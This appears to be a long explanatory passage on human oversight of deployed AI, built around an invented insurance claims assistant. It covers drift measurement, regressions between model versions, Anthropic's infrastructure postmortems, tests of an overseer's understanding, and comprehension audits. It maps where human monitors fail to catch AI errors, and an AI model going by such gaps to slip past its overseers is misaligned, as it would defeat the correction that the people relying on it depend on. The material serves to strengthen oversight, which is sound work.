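According to the same account, ChatGPT's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse in some cases, although OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. The account also reports that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. An agreeable answer can do more damage to someone seeking that kind of advice than to someone asking for a recipe, so the old tests had become less adequate even for the old model.

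### When the model stays the same

In the summer of 2025, some users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three faults in the infrastructure that runs the models:

- From 5 August, some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers configured for much longer texts. At first this affected about 0.8% of requests. A routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across servers then increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August.
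- From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious syntax errors into code.
- In the same week, new code for choosing the next token exposed an old fault in a compiler, the software that prepares programs for the chips. The most probable token sometimes vanished from consideration. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding this fault, and Anthropic removed it in the belief that it had fixed the cause.

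Anthropic's tests did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could read. The complaints also conflicted, because a user whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, while others noticed nothing. On 12 September, more than five weeks after the first fault began, Anthropic announced in its public status report, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the causes. It has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers.

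A case from 2026 is more useful to overseers because someone outside the company measured the change. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* is about Claude Code, an agent that writes software. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because some users were waiting a very long time for answers. On 26 March, it released code meant to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after an hour's break. Because of a bug, the code deleted it again on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt limiting the length of Claude's messages.

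Customers who used the same models directly, without Claude Code, were unaffected. Weeks of internal testing had found nothing wrong with the new line in the prompt, but broader tests later showed a 3% drop on one test. Human and automated reviewers had missed the bug, as had several kinds of test. It appeared only after a break, and an unrelated experiment hid it in most of the sessions where staff might have seen it.

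Meanwhile, according to InfoQ (2026), a user named Stella Laurenzo had analysed 6,852 of her own session files, containing 234,760 tool calls, and found that Claude had shifted from researching first towards editing first. The symptoms she described closely fit Anthropic's account, though that account does not confirm everything in her report.

The insurer could do something similar with much less data. If the assistant typically searches a customer's policy four times before a decision in May but only twice in June, something has changed, even if nobody announced it. The overseer would still have to check whether the decisions are worse, since two well-chosen searches may be enough.

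Anthropic told users about the lower reasoning effort in a message inside the product. Most kept the new default, and many complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Users can therefore know which setting has changed without knowing how it will affect their work.

### Measuring drift

A drift measure compares recent data with data from a reference period. One common measure is the *population stability index* (PSI), which divides cases into categories and compares the share in each:

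PSI = sum over all categories of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Suppose the invented claims assistant gives one of three reasons for each refusal, and the shares change between spring and autumn:

| Reason for refusal | Spring | Autumn | Contribution to the PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy does not cover the loss | 50% | 40% | (0.4 − 0.5) × ln(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.022 |
| Papers are missing | 30% | 30% | 0 |
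| The customer claimed too late | 20% | 30% | (0.3 − 0.2) × ln(0.3/0.2) ≈ 0.041 |

The total is about 0.063. By convention, people treat a value below 0.1 as too small to act on, so no alarm goes off. But the assistant now refuses 50% more claims for lateness. Out of 50 refusals a day, 15 are now for lateness instead of 10. If the extra five come from a new model that confuses the day and the month on some invoices, five customers a day are losing money they are owed.

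The fixed alarm level also doesn't account for the number of cases. If the underlying shares have not changed, chance produces an average PSI of about 2/*n* with three categories and *n* cases. That average is 0.04 for one day's 50 refusals, so a value of 0.063 is unremarkable. It falls to about 0.0013 for a month's 1,500 refusals, and 0.063 is almost fifty times as large. The overseer should investigate the monthly figure and ignore the daily one, although both are below 0.1.

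A high PSI, on the other hand, may have an ordinary explanation. Between winter and July, the insurer's mix of motor, home and travel claims moved from 70/25/5 to 60/20/20, which gives a PSI of about 0.23. People travel in summer, so the same shift would recur every year. The alarm would still be useful the first time, because the intake classifier handles travel claims poorly. From then on, the overseer could compare each July with the previous one.

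Some changes barely affect the shares, as with the stale search index. The same would happen if a court ruled that a common flood exclusion was invalid. Customers would send the same claims and the assistant would make the same decisions, but many of those decisions would now be wrong. Comparing inputs or outputs over time would not reveal this. Someone has to know about the ruling or check a sample of decisions against the current law.

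Averages can also hide a change that affects only some customers. The assessment catalogue by Poretschkin and colleagues lists "control of dynamics" as a separate risk area under fairness and transparency as well as reliability. The insurer could, for example, calculate its drift measures separately for older customers, though chance variation is larger in smaller groups.

### Newly wrong cases

When the supplier releases a new version, the insurer can run both versions on the same claims. Suppose it uses 1,000 old claims with known correct decisions, and accuracy rises from 94% to 95.5%:

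| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 915 | 25 | 940 |
| Old version wrong | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Total | 955 | 45 | 1,000 |

The new version corrects 40 of the old version's 60 errors but introduces 25 new ones. Researchers call these new errors *negative flips*, and an overseer has more reason to worry about them than about the 20 old errors that remain.

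Suppose all 60 of the old version's errors were in travel claims and photographed invoices. The overseer has learned to check all of these, and she recognises 60% of the errors she sees, so she misses 24. The new version makes only 20 errors there, and she misses 8. But it also makes 25 new errors in typed home claims, which she has learned not to check, so she misses them all. The number of uncaught errors rises from 24 to 33, even though the assistant's total errors fall from 60 to 45.

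Some of the 25 may be due to chance. About 6% of the assistant's decisions change when the overseer sends the same claims again. Two runs of the old version on 1,000 claims would therefore differ on about 60, almost as many as the 65 that changed between versions. The insurer should run each claim about ten times on each version. It could then count a claim as newly wrong only if the old version was right in at least nine runs and the new version in no more than five.

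Even if this check confirms the 25 and the 40, the overall improvement could be due to chance. If the two versions were equally accurate on claims in general, 65 changed cases would still split at least as unevenly as 40 to 25 about 8% of the time.

*MUSCLE* (2024) found negative flips in many language model updates, even within one model family, and more of them when the new version was only slightly better. In the worst cases, the rate was above 60%. The rate was high for dialogue summaries partly because their quality score is continuous and responds to small changes in the text.

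*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested whether signals such as the model's confidence and the size of the shift between the two versions' outputs can predict which cases will flip when the right answers are unknown. It found that none of them works everywhere, so the insurer needs claims with known answers.

### The Bansal experiment

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested how negative flips affect people who have learned a system's weaknesses. Paid online workers played a game in which an AI adviser called Marvin labelled objects as defective or not. The researchers had assigned the correct labels at random, so workers could learn when to trust Marvin but not how to judge the objects themselves.

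For each object, a worker could accept Marvin's label or have the correct one computed. Accepting a correct label earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so a worker who accepted every label would break even on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). To earn money, workers had to discover the pattern in Marvin's errors. For example, Marvin might mislabel every blue square.

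Halfway through the 150 rounds, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For some workers, the errors kept the same pattern. Others got a compatible update, which introduced no new errors. For example, Marvin might now be wrong only about small blue squares. A third group got an incompatible update, which introduced errors in cases Marvin had previously got right.

The compatible update improved the workers' results. With the incompatible update, they did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin, because they lost 16 cents for each mistake they made while learning the new pattern. Their performance later stabilised. An overseer would probably adapt more slowly, because an insurer may hear about a wrong decision only months later, whereas a game shows the result of each choice immediately. But unlike the workers, she can read the claim and may notice that a decision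 makes no sense.

Bansal and colleagues also defined a *compatibility score*, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. For the insurer's two versions, it is 915/940, or about 97%. They trained pairs of classifiers to predict reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital, using 200 examples for the old version and 5,000 for the new one. The new version was better every time, but the compatibility scores ranged from 40% to 76%.

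Developers can raise the score by adding a penalty for new errors during training:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on the cases that the old version got right

A larger λ makes the new version more compatible. In these experiments, developers could often gain some compatibility while losing little accuracy, but high compatibility reduced accuracy more. In *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020) fitted the penalty to individual users and improved the trade-off by about 20% on average, and by much more for a few people. The insurer could use such a penalty for its own intake classifier, but it has no control over how the supplier trains the language model.

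A later study, *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2023), tested whether people notice an update at all. Its 252 participants used face recognition to search for matches to historical portraits. Each person did eight searches, and for each one the researchers secretly chose either an old model or a much more accurate new one. After every search but the first, participants said whether they thought the model had changed.

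Participants correctly judged whether the model had changed 49% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. They reported a change in 57% of cases where the model had changed and in 62% of cases where it had not. The old model returned 378 results on average and the new one 20, and participants could see these numbers when they answered. Someone who has worked with one system for months might do better than participants did after a few searches, but the result is still a reason not to rely on an overseer's impression that the assistant "feels the same".

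### Rules for when to look again

The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a *substantial modification*. This is a change to a system already on the market or in use that the supplier did not plan for in the original conformity assessment, which checks a high-risk system against the Act's requirements. The change must also affect the system's compliance with those requirements or alter its intended purpose. If the organisation using the system makes the change, it takes on the supplier's duties. Where a system continues to learn in use, changes that the supplier determined in advance and described in the technical file do not count as substantial modifications.

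The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices, called a *predetermined change control plan*. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, the methods it will use to develop, test and release them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again each time. In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA also asks manufacturers to explain how they will tell users about the changes.

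Approving planned changes in advance is sensible, because a manufacturer that needed new approval for every correction might leave faults in place. But a change that needs no new approval can still make an overseer's knowledge out of date. Suppose a plan allows a manufacturer to retrain a system that detects bleeds on scans, as long as it finds at least 90% of them. The retrained version might find 92% instead of 91% and still miss a kind of bleed that the old version always found. A radiologist who had stopped looking for that kind would need to know that the new version misses it.

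Neither rule covers the hypothetical insurer, because its assistant is not a medical device and is probably not high-risk. The insurer has to decide for itself when its overseer should re-examine the assistant.

### A procedure for the insurer

1. *Freeze versions where possible.* The insurer asks the supplier for a dated release that stays the same until the insurer switches, and keeps saved copies of the prompt, the harness settings and the assistant's notes on garages. Freezing has limits, since suppliers eventually withdraw old releases and the faults of August 2025 affected models whose version had not changed.

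2. *Keep a fixed test set.* The insurer runs the same 1,000 claims before every planned change and once a week in between. The weekly run would detect a large infrastructure fault but not a small one. Suppose a quarter of misrouted requests lead to a wrong decision. If 16% of requests go astray, the number of errors rises from 45 to about 85, which is hard to miss. At 0.8%, there are only about two extra errors, far fewer than the normal variation from week to week. The insurer should add recent claims as a second set, because the fixed one will gradually stop resembling what customers send.

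3. *Require notice of changes.* The contract should cover changes to default settings and safeguards as well as new models, and give the insurer a period in which both versions are available for comparison. Inside the insurer, anyone who edits the prompt or reloads the index records it where the overseer will see it.

4. *Brief the overseer on what differs.* A note that accuracy has risen to 95.5% won't help her decide what to check. It would be better to write, "The new version handles photographed invoices well. It now makes mistakes on typed home claims with more than one invoice, so check those." In user studies with 225 people in three fields, *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) found that such descriptions can help people correct an AI system's failures and rely on it where it is more accurate.

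5. *Set conditions that trigger a new review.* The insurer already plans a review every three months and after any change to a component, which should include changes to settings. It writes down the other triggers in advance, so that nobody has to argue in a busy week about whether something is important enough:
   - the fixed test set produces five or more newly wrong cases in a type of claim that the overseer does not routinely check;
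   - a monthly drift measure passes 0.1, or a smaller shift is too large to be chance;
   - the error rate in the overseer's random sample doubles over a month;
   - the insurer starts selling a new kind of policy, or a court or regulator changes what a correct decision is.

In a review, the overseer can use the map to find which components the change could affect, and recheck only the answers on her list that depend on them. If the data team replaces the intake classifier, for example, she needs to retest which policy the search index fetches for a vague travel claim, but what she knows about the payment tool's ten-minute delay still holds.

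## Checking that the overseer understands, and acting when they do not

An overseer may read every notice of a change to the system and still misunderstand some of them. Asking her how well she understands the system is the easiest check, but people are poor judges of their own understanding.

### Why self-report is weak evidence

Rozenblit and Keil demonstrated the problem in *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002). They asked students to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood everyday devices such as a zip, a flush toilet, a cylinder lock and a speedometer. The students then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of these devices work and rated themselves again. On average, their ratings fell. The students were much less overconfident about procedures, film plots and facts such as capital cities.

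Rozenblit and Keil suggest that people mistake what they could work out with a device in front of them for what they already know. People also rarely have to explain a device, so they seldom discover the gaps in their knowledge.

An overseer who reads the claims assistant's reasons every day may overrate her understanding in the same way. She has more reason to understand the assistant than a student has to understand a lock, and she may judge her understanding more accurately. But the insurer can't know that unless it tests her and compares the result with her own judgement. If it still wants her to rate herself, it should first have her write out an explanation of how the assistant works.

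### Five ways to test an overseer

| Test | Example at the invented insurer | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction test | The overseer reads a claim and says what the assistant will do with it | Whether her mental model matches the assistant's behaviour |
| "What if" questions | "The search index returns nothing for a home claim. What does the assistant do, and what do you see?" | Whether she knows how a change in one component affects the others |
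| Pausing a simulation | A trainer replays a busy day, stops it and asks how many payments are waiting | Whether she knows what is going on at that moment |
| Planted faults | A colleague slips claims with known errors into her day's work | Whether she notices failures while doing her normal job |
| Unaided oral explanation | She explains a refusal to a colleague without notes or AI, and answers follow-up questions | Whether she can work out causes, and where her knowledge ends |

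These tests can give different results for the same person. The handler who has noticed that the assistant makes more mistakes on Mondays would do well on a prediction test, but she could not answer a question about the Sunday reload that causes the mistakes.

Pausing a simulation to question the person using it is an established method in research on situation awareness. In Endsley's version, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the experimenter stops the simulation at a random moment, blanks the displays, asks the person what is happening and what will happen next, and then compares the answers with the simulator's record. SAGAT tests whether the person had the facts in mind, but someone can score well without knowing how the system works.

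Planting faults is the most direct way to estimate what share of faulty claims the overseer recognises. If she finds 12 of 20, the estimate is 60%, but with so few faults the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. The colleague who plants them has to make sure none leads to a real payment.

### A worked prediction test

Suppose the claims assistant approves 75% of claims and either refuses the rest or asks for more documents. The overseer reads 40 randomly chosen claims and predicts whether the assistant will approve each one. She gets 34 right.

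That sounds good, but someone who always guessed "approve" would get about 30. To see whether 34 could be luck, imagine a person with a 75% chance of being right each time. Their chance of exactly *k* correct predictions is

C(40, k) × 0.75ᵏ × 0.25⁴⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* claims out of 40. Adding this up from *k* = 34 to *k* = 40 gives about 0.10, so that person would do at least as well as the overseer about one time in ten.

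The overseer's score is even less impressive when compared with that of an experienced claims handler who has never seen the assistant. The assistant decides about 95% of claims correctly, so the handler would score about 38 out of 40 by predicting the correct decision every time. A random sample of claims therefore tests knowledge of insurance much more than knowledge of the assistant.

The insurer can make the test more informative by choosing the kinds of claims that the assistant sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. The assistant's current version gets 45 of the 1,000 claims in the fixed test set wrong. The insurer picks 20 of these, ten that the assistant wrongly approves and ten for which it wrongly withholds approval. For each, the insurer adds a similar claim that the assistant decides correctly. Someone who always guessed "approve" would now score 20 out of 40, and so would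 the handler who always predicted the correct decision.

On this test, a person guessing at random would score 34 or more only about once in 240,000 attempts. The insurer can also set a more useful pass mark. With the random sample, the overseer would need 35 correct predictions for the chance of doing that well by luck to fall below 5%, and someone who can predict 80% of such claims would reach 35 only about 16% of the time. With the selected claims, 26 is enough, and someone who can predict just 70% of these harder claims would reach it about 81% of the time.

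Suppose she takes the new test and scores 30:

| What the assistant does | Claims | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Rightly approves | 10 | 9 |
| Rightly withholds approval | 10 | 9 |
| Wrongly withholds approval | 10 | 9 |
| Wrongly approves | 10 | 3 |

The total is far better than chance, but there is a serious gap in her understanding. She expects the assistant to notice when a policy does not cover a loss, and in seven of these ten cases it doesn't notice. She is therefore unlikely to check the payments that most need checking. Ten claims are too few to measure the gap precisely, so the insurer should test her on more wrong approvals.

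Her score on selected claims does not estimate how often she would be right on an ordinary day. The insurer should also use claims that the assistant decides the same way every time, since nobody can predict a decision that varies at random. She will remember the claims, so every retest needs new ones.

### Whether relying on AI weakens understanding

An overseer who passes such a test may later lose her understanding. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing AI erodes the abilities it requires. At the insurer, someone who approves the assistant's drafts all day no longer practises deciding claims.

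*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on a related effect. The participants were 52 software developers who had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks with Trio, and half also had access to an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. All 52 then took a 27-point quiz, without AI, on Trio's concepts, reading code and finding errors.

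The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, about 15% of the available points, although Shen and Tamkin give the difference as 17%. If AI had no effect, a gap this large would occur only about 1% of the time. The AI group was not significantly faster, but everyone in it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people in the other group did not.

The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, a skill people need to check AI-written code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because developers without AI had more practice. The median developer in that group ran into three errors and had to resolve them alone, while the median developer in the AI group ran into one.

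How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal:

| Use of the AI assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
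| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These groups are tiny. The developers also chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked good questions may have been better learners anyway. The AI group reported learning less, so self-reports correctly showed, on average, which group had learned less, but an employer couldn't have used them to tell which developers had understood.

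The experiment lasted about an hour, and the participants were learning a code library, not the behaviour of an AI system. Other results are mixed. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes trials with 1,222 participants in which AI help improved immediate performance but made people do worse once they no longer had it, mainly those who had asked for solutions instead of hints. It also describes a supervised study of 211 people in which access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of that gain remained a week later, and it was concentrated among people who had used the assistant to explain concepts.

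This suggests that the danger for an overseer comes more from letting AI do the thinking than from using it at all. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026), a theoretical paper, proposes screens that ask people for their own prediction before showing the AI's output, and logs of how well people perform without help. The insurer's overseer could decide ten of her sampled claims each day before seeing the assistant's decision. This would take little extra time, since she opens those claims anyway, and a falling score would be an early sign that she was losing the skill.

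### A minimum level of understanding

A test of the overseer's understanding also needs a standard. *Position: Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding* (Lin, Ge and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Cognitive Integrity Threshold, which is the least a person in a given role, working with AI help, must understand for their oversight to be meaningful. A person below this threshold can still click "approve", but doing so doesn't protect anyone.

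The threshold consists of three capacities, and strength in one can't make up for a lack of another:

- *Verification* is the ability to find unsupported steps and contradictions in an output, even when it reads well. The insurer's overseer notices that a fluent refusal cites a clause from the wrong policy.
- *Reconstruction* is the ability to work out the reasoning without the system's summary. She can establish from the customer's letters and the policy whether the refusal was right.
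- *Boundary awareness* is the ability to recognise when the work should stop or go to someone else. She sees that a claim turns on a new court ruling and sends it to a lawyer.

Lin and colleagues don't expect people to be able to do the whole job by hand. A developer, for example, must know what a program assumes and how it can fail, but need not remember the exact syntax of the programming language. Organisations should test people's understanding while they work without AI help, for example by asking them to find a bug planted in a program or an error planted in a patient's record.

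Lin and colleagues also claim that oversight often collapses suddenly at the threshold instead of declining steadily, because the AI makes up for gaps in people's understanding as long as everything is normal. The gaps become visible only when something goes wrong and people have to reconstruct what happened. This is plausible, but they offer no measurements of such a collapse and do not say where the threshold lies for any job, so each organisation would have to set its own pass mark and could set it too low.

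### Comprehension audits

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, turn the idea into a procedure with consequences. They designed it for companies that develop the most advanced AI, where AI now writes most of the new code. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They would examine the researchers responsible for a piece of work, but much of the procedure would also suit overseers.

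Auditors from outside the team follow its work and choose what to examine. They may pick an experiment or a change because it is important or new, or because nobody seems to have reviewed it closely. They should also pick some at random to show trends. If the responsible people don't understand 25% of a company's projects, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one such project. If they don't understand 5%, the auditors would need 90 audits for the same chance.

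The auditors prepare without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice. For up to about 90 minutes, the team explains what it built, why, and how it fails. Team members may use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions. No single person has to know everything, as long as someone on the team can answer each important question.

The required depth depends on the subject:

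- *deep understanding* of the design, of how the software behaves and of the process the team followed;
- *familiarity* with the main findings and the analysis of results;
- *limited* understanding of the model's internals and the root causes of its behaviour, where nobody has to know more than the field does.

The grade is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure, and one critical gap means a failure. After a failure, the company must hold back every release that depends on the work until the team has closed the gap and the auditors have verified the fix. Teams can appeal. A unit that fails repeatedly loses permission to release anything and must withdraw the affected releases. The company must not discipline individuals for a failed audit, because people who fear punishment have a reason to hide what they don't know.

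Bodkin and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional team whose software tests many versions of a model and automatically promotes the one with the best score. The team explains the design well. An auditor asks what happens to a test run that stops early, and the team leader says the software leaves it out of the ranking. When a colleague is asked to show this in the code, he or she finds that the software instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. An unfinished run could therefore win on results it never produced, and nobody present knows whether this has happened. The team fails the audit, although colleagues had reviewed every change to its code.

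In a second invented case, an engineer reruns a test after a strange result and can't justify discarding the first run. He passes the audit, with a recommendation to be more rigorous, because he knows what he did and sees the flaw when the auditors raise it. The audit measures understanding, and someone who understands a system can still make a bad decision about it.

### Human review in open-source projects

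To see whether human attention is falling, Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024 with the nine months to June 2026. At least 17% of proposed changes showed traces of AI by the end, and the median regular contributor submitted 183% more code.

Among merged changes without traces of AI, the share reviewed by another person stayed at about 80%. The share was about 8 percentage points lower for changes with such traces, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted projects by number of contributors. Reviewers' comments fell much more clearly. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 46% as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024 on changes without traces of AI, and 36% as many on changes with them.

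Fewer comments could mean that reviewers read less carefully, that the code contains fewer obvious mistakes, or that automated reviewers now catch the small ones. Bodkin and colleagues call the decline "suggestive" rather than proof that people understand less. It is a good reason to test people's understanding directly, which the researchers haven't yet done.

### Objections to the audits

An obvious objection is that the audits take too much time. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take three months, with about 1,000 hours of auditors' time (about 45 per audit) and 150 hours of the company's, excluding the work of giving the auditors access. They consider this well worth it for a few companies with large resources, but accept that the method may be hard to extend to many others. The insurer could not spare that much time, but a colleague from the data team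 could question the overseer about one component for half an hour every three months.

Teams might also rehearse their answers. Bodkin and colleagues rely on short notice, secret agendas and follow-up questions to expose this, and on not blaming individuals to make it less tempting. These measures should work against a team that has a few days to prepare, but they are weaker against one that has learned over several years what auditors usually ask. Rehearsal would matter less at the insurer, because an overseer who studies for the examination and remembers the material is better prepared for real faults. A surprise retest two months later would show whether she remembers it.

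The most serious weakness is that nobody has tried the audits. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the grading criteria as immature. In the pilot they propose, two auditors would grade each team separately and would have to agree at least 90% of the time. But if the pilot found no gaps, nobody could tell whether the staff understood their work or the audits couldn't detect what they had misunderstood.

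Even imperfect audits may help. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, but neither promise includes testing what the staff understand.

### Checklists and empirical tests for Article 14

Inspectors who enforce Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will face the same problem on a larger scale. Article 26 requires organisations to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, so *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* is a little unfair when it criticises such rules for requiring a human's presence without specifying the human's competence. But neither article gives a way to measure competence, training or authority.

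An inspector could use a checklist to confirm that the overseer has completed a course and has the instructions for use and a button that stops the system. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes a choice between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and empirical tests of oversight, which take more resources and depend on the setting.

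The insurer's overseer could satisfy every item on such a checklist and still correctly predict only three of the ten wrong approvals. A prediction test would reveal this, but the result applies only to her and to the current version of the assistant. An inspector responsible for a thousand companies could not design a new test for each one.

Checklists suit conditions that are either present or absent, such as a working stop button. A regulator could also require organisations to test their overseers' understanding, and then inspect the questions, the pass mark and the results. Organisations would be tempted to set easy tests. The inspector could limit this by asking how someone who always gives the same answer would score.

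### When understanding falls short

Lin and colleagues name three options when people can't reach the threshold: redesign how they work with the system, change the human role, or give the responsibility to someone else. In more detail, the insurer could choose among these:

| Response | When it helps | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Train the overseer | One person can learn what is missing | She forgets, and the system changes |
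| Divide the knowledge among several people | There is too much for one person | Nobody may know how the parts interact |
| Simplify the system | A part adds more confusion than benefit | The system may perform worse |
| Narrow the operating conditions | The failures she can't predict occur in identifiable cases | People have to do more of the work |
| Slow the system | She understands it, but not fast enough | Customers wait |
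| Use AI to explain the AI | There is too much output to read | The explanation may be wrong |
| Do not deploy the system | Nothing else reduces the risk enough | The organisation loses the benefits |

Training is the first step for the overseer who could not predict the assistant's wrong approvals. The insurer can show her thirty, have her predict each one and explain what the assistant missed. A general course on AI would probably help much less, because, as Lin and colleagues note, familiarity with a tool does not improve people's reasoning about the work itself. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) also warns that too much explanatory information can lead people to give up on understanding the AI and follow it blindly.

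If several people share the knowledge, the insurer should test them together and ask about the links between their components. The person who knows the search index and the person who knows the payment tool may each pass a separate test even if neither knows what happens to payments during a reload. These people also have to be reachable when something breaks. For important systems, Bodkin and colleagues would give a team about two months to restore its knowledge after an expert leaves. If the team didn't manage this, it would have to stop extending that person's work.

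Simplifying can be as easy as switching off the assistant's notes on garages. The overseer then has one fewer thing to check when two similar claims get different decisions, and the insurer can compare error rates with and without the notes to see whether they were useful.

Narrowing is more reliable than training when the difficult cases are easy to identify. Suppose most of the wrong approvals she fails to predict are home claims with several invoices, and 40 of these arrive each day. If a handler needs ten minutes to decide one without the assistant, sending them all to handlers takes 400 minutes, or nearly one person's working day. The extra labour is expensive, but the change works immediately, and the insurer can end it once she passes a new test. The insurer also needs to check that the right claims reach handlers, because the intake classifier will mislabel some home claims.

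A longer delay before payment would not help her catch wrong approvals, because she doesn't recognise them however long she looks. The delay would help if she recognised them in the test but ran out of time at work.

The experiments on learning give some support for using AI explanations, which are easy to get, provided the overseer asks questions to understand and doesn't just accept a verdict. But the explanation may be wrong, as the work of METR's analysis agents sometimes was, and if it comes from a model related to the one that made the decision, it may contain the same mistake. The insurer can let the overseer study with AI and then test her without it.

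### When supervision is not possible

Some shortfalls in an overseer's understanding can't be fixed, and Manheim and Homewood conclude that meaningful supervision is not always possible. They want whoever builds or deploys a system to argue, for each risk, that the chosen oversight is sufficient. Having a human in the loop doesn't establish this. If the overseer can't detect the failures in question, the organisation can blame them when a failure occurs but is not protected against it. Lin and colleagues would in that case hold the people who designed the role responsible instead.

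Such a system can still be acceptable. A car's fuel injection works far too fast for a person to watch each action, so engineers define its limits in advance and build them into the controls. Manheim and Homewood accept this approach for narrow systems when people can fully describe the situations that may arise. They also accept a lack of oversight where failures do little harm, as in some text-based games, though they warn that developers can easily use this as an excuse.

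Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, apply a similar idea to agents whose situations nobody can fully describe. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for a research leader. If she approved every message, the agent would save her little work, but if she looked only at overall patterns, she might notice harm too late. They propose that, before the agent starts, she set rules, values and conditions for handing a matter back to her. She would then inspect what the agent did and revise them.

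This makes the overseer's task more manageable, but to write a useful rule she still has to foresee what could go wrong and understand how the agent will interpret the rule. Baum and colleagues recognise that this way of working can fail at several points, including when the rules are specified, when the agent should follow them and during the later inspection. Their account is philosophical, and they have not tested whether people can write such rules well.

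The hourly limit on payments caps the insurer's loss from overpaying, but no similar limit can catch a plausible refusal of a valid claim, and a customer who has lost a home may not be able to wait for an appeal. If the overseer can't learn to recognise these refusals, the insurer should not let the assistant refuse claims at all. The assistant could still approve claims, and a human handler could decide each claim it would have refused, without seeing the assistant's draft. At 50 such claims a day and ten minutes each, this would take 500 minutes, slightly more than one person's working day.
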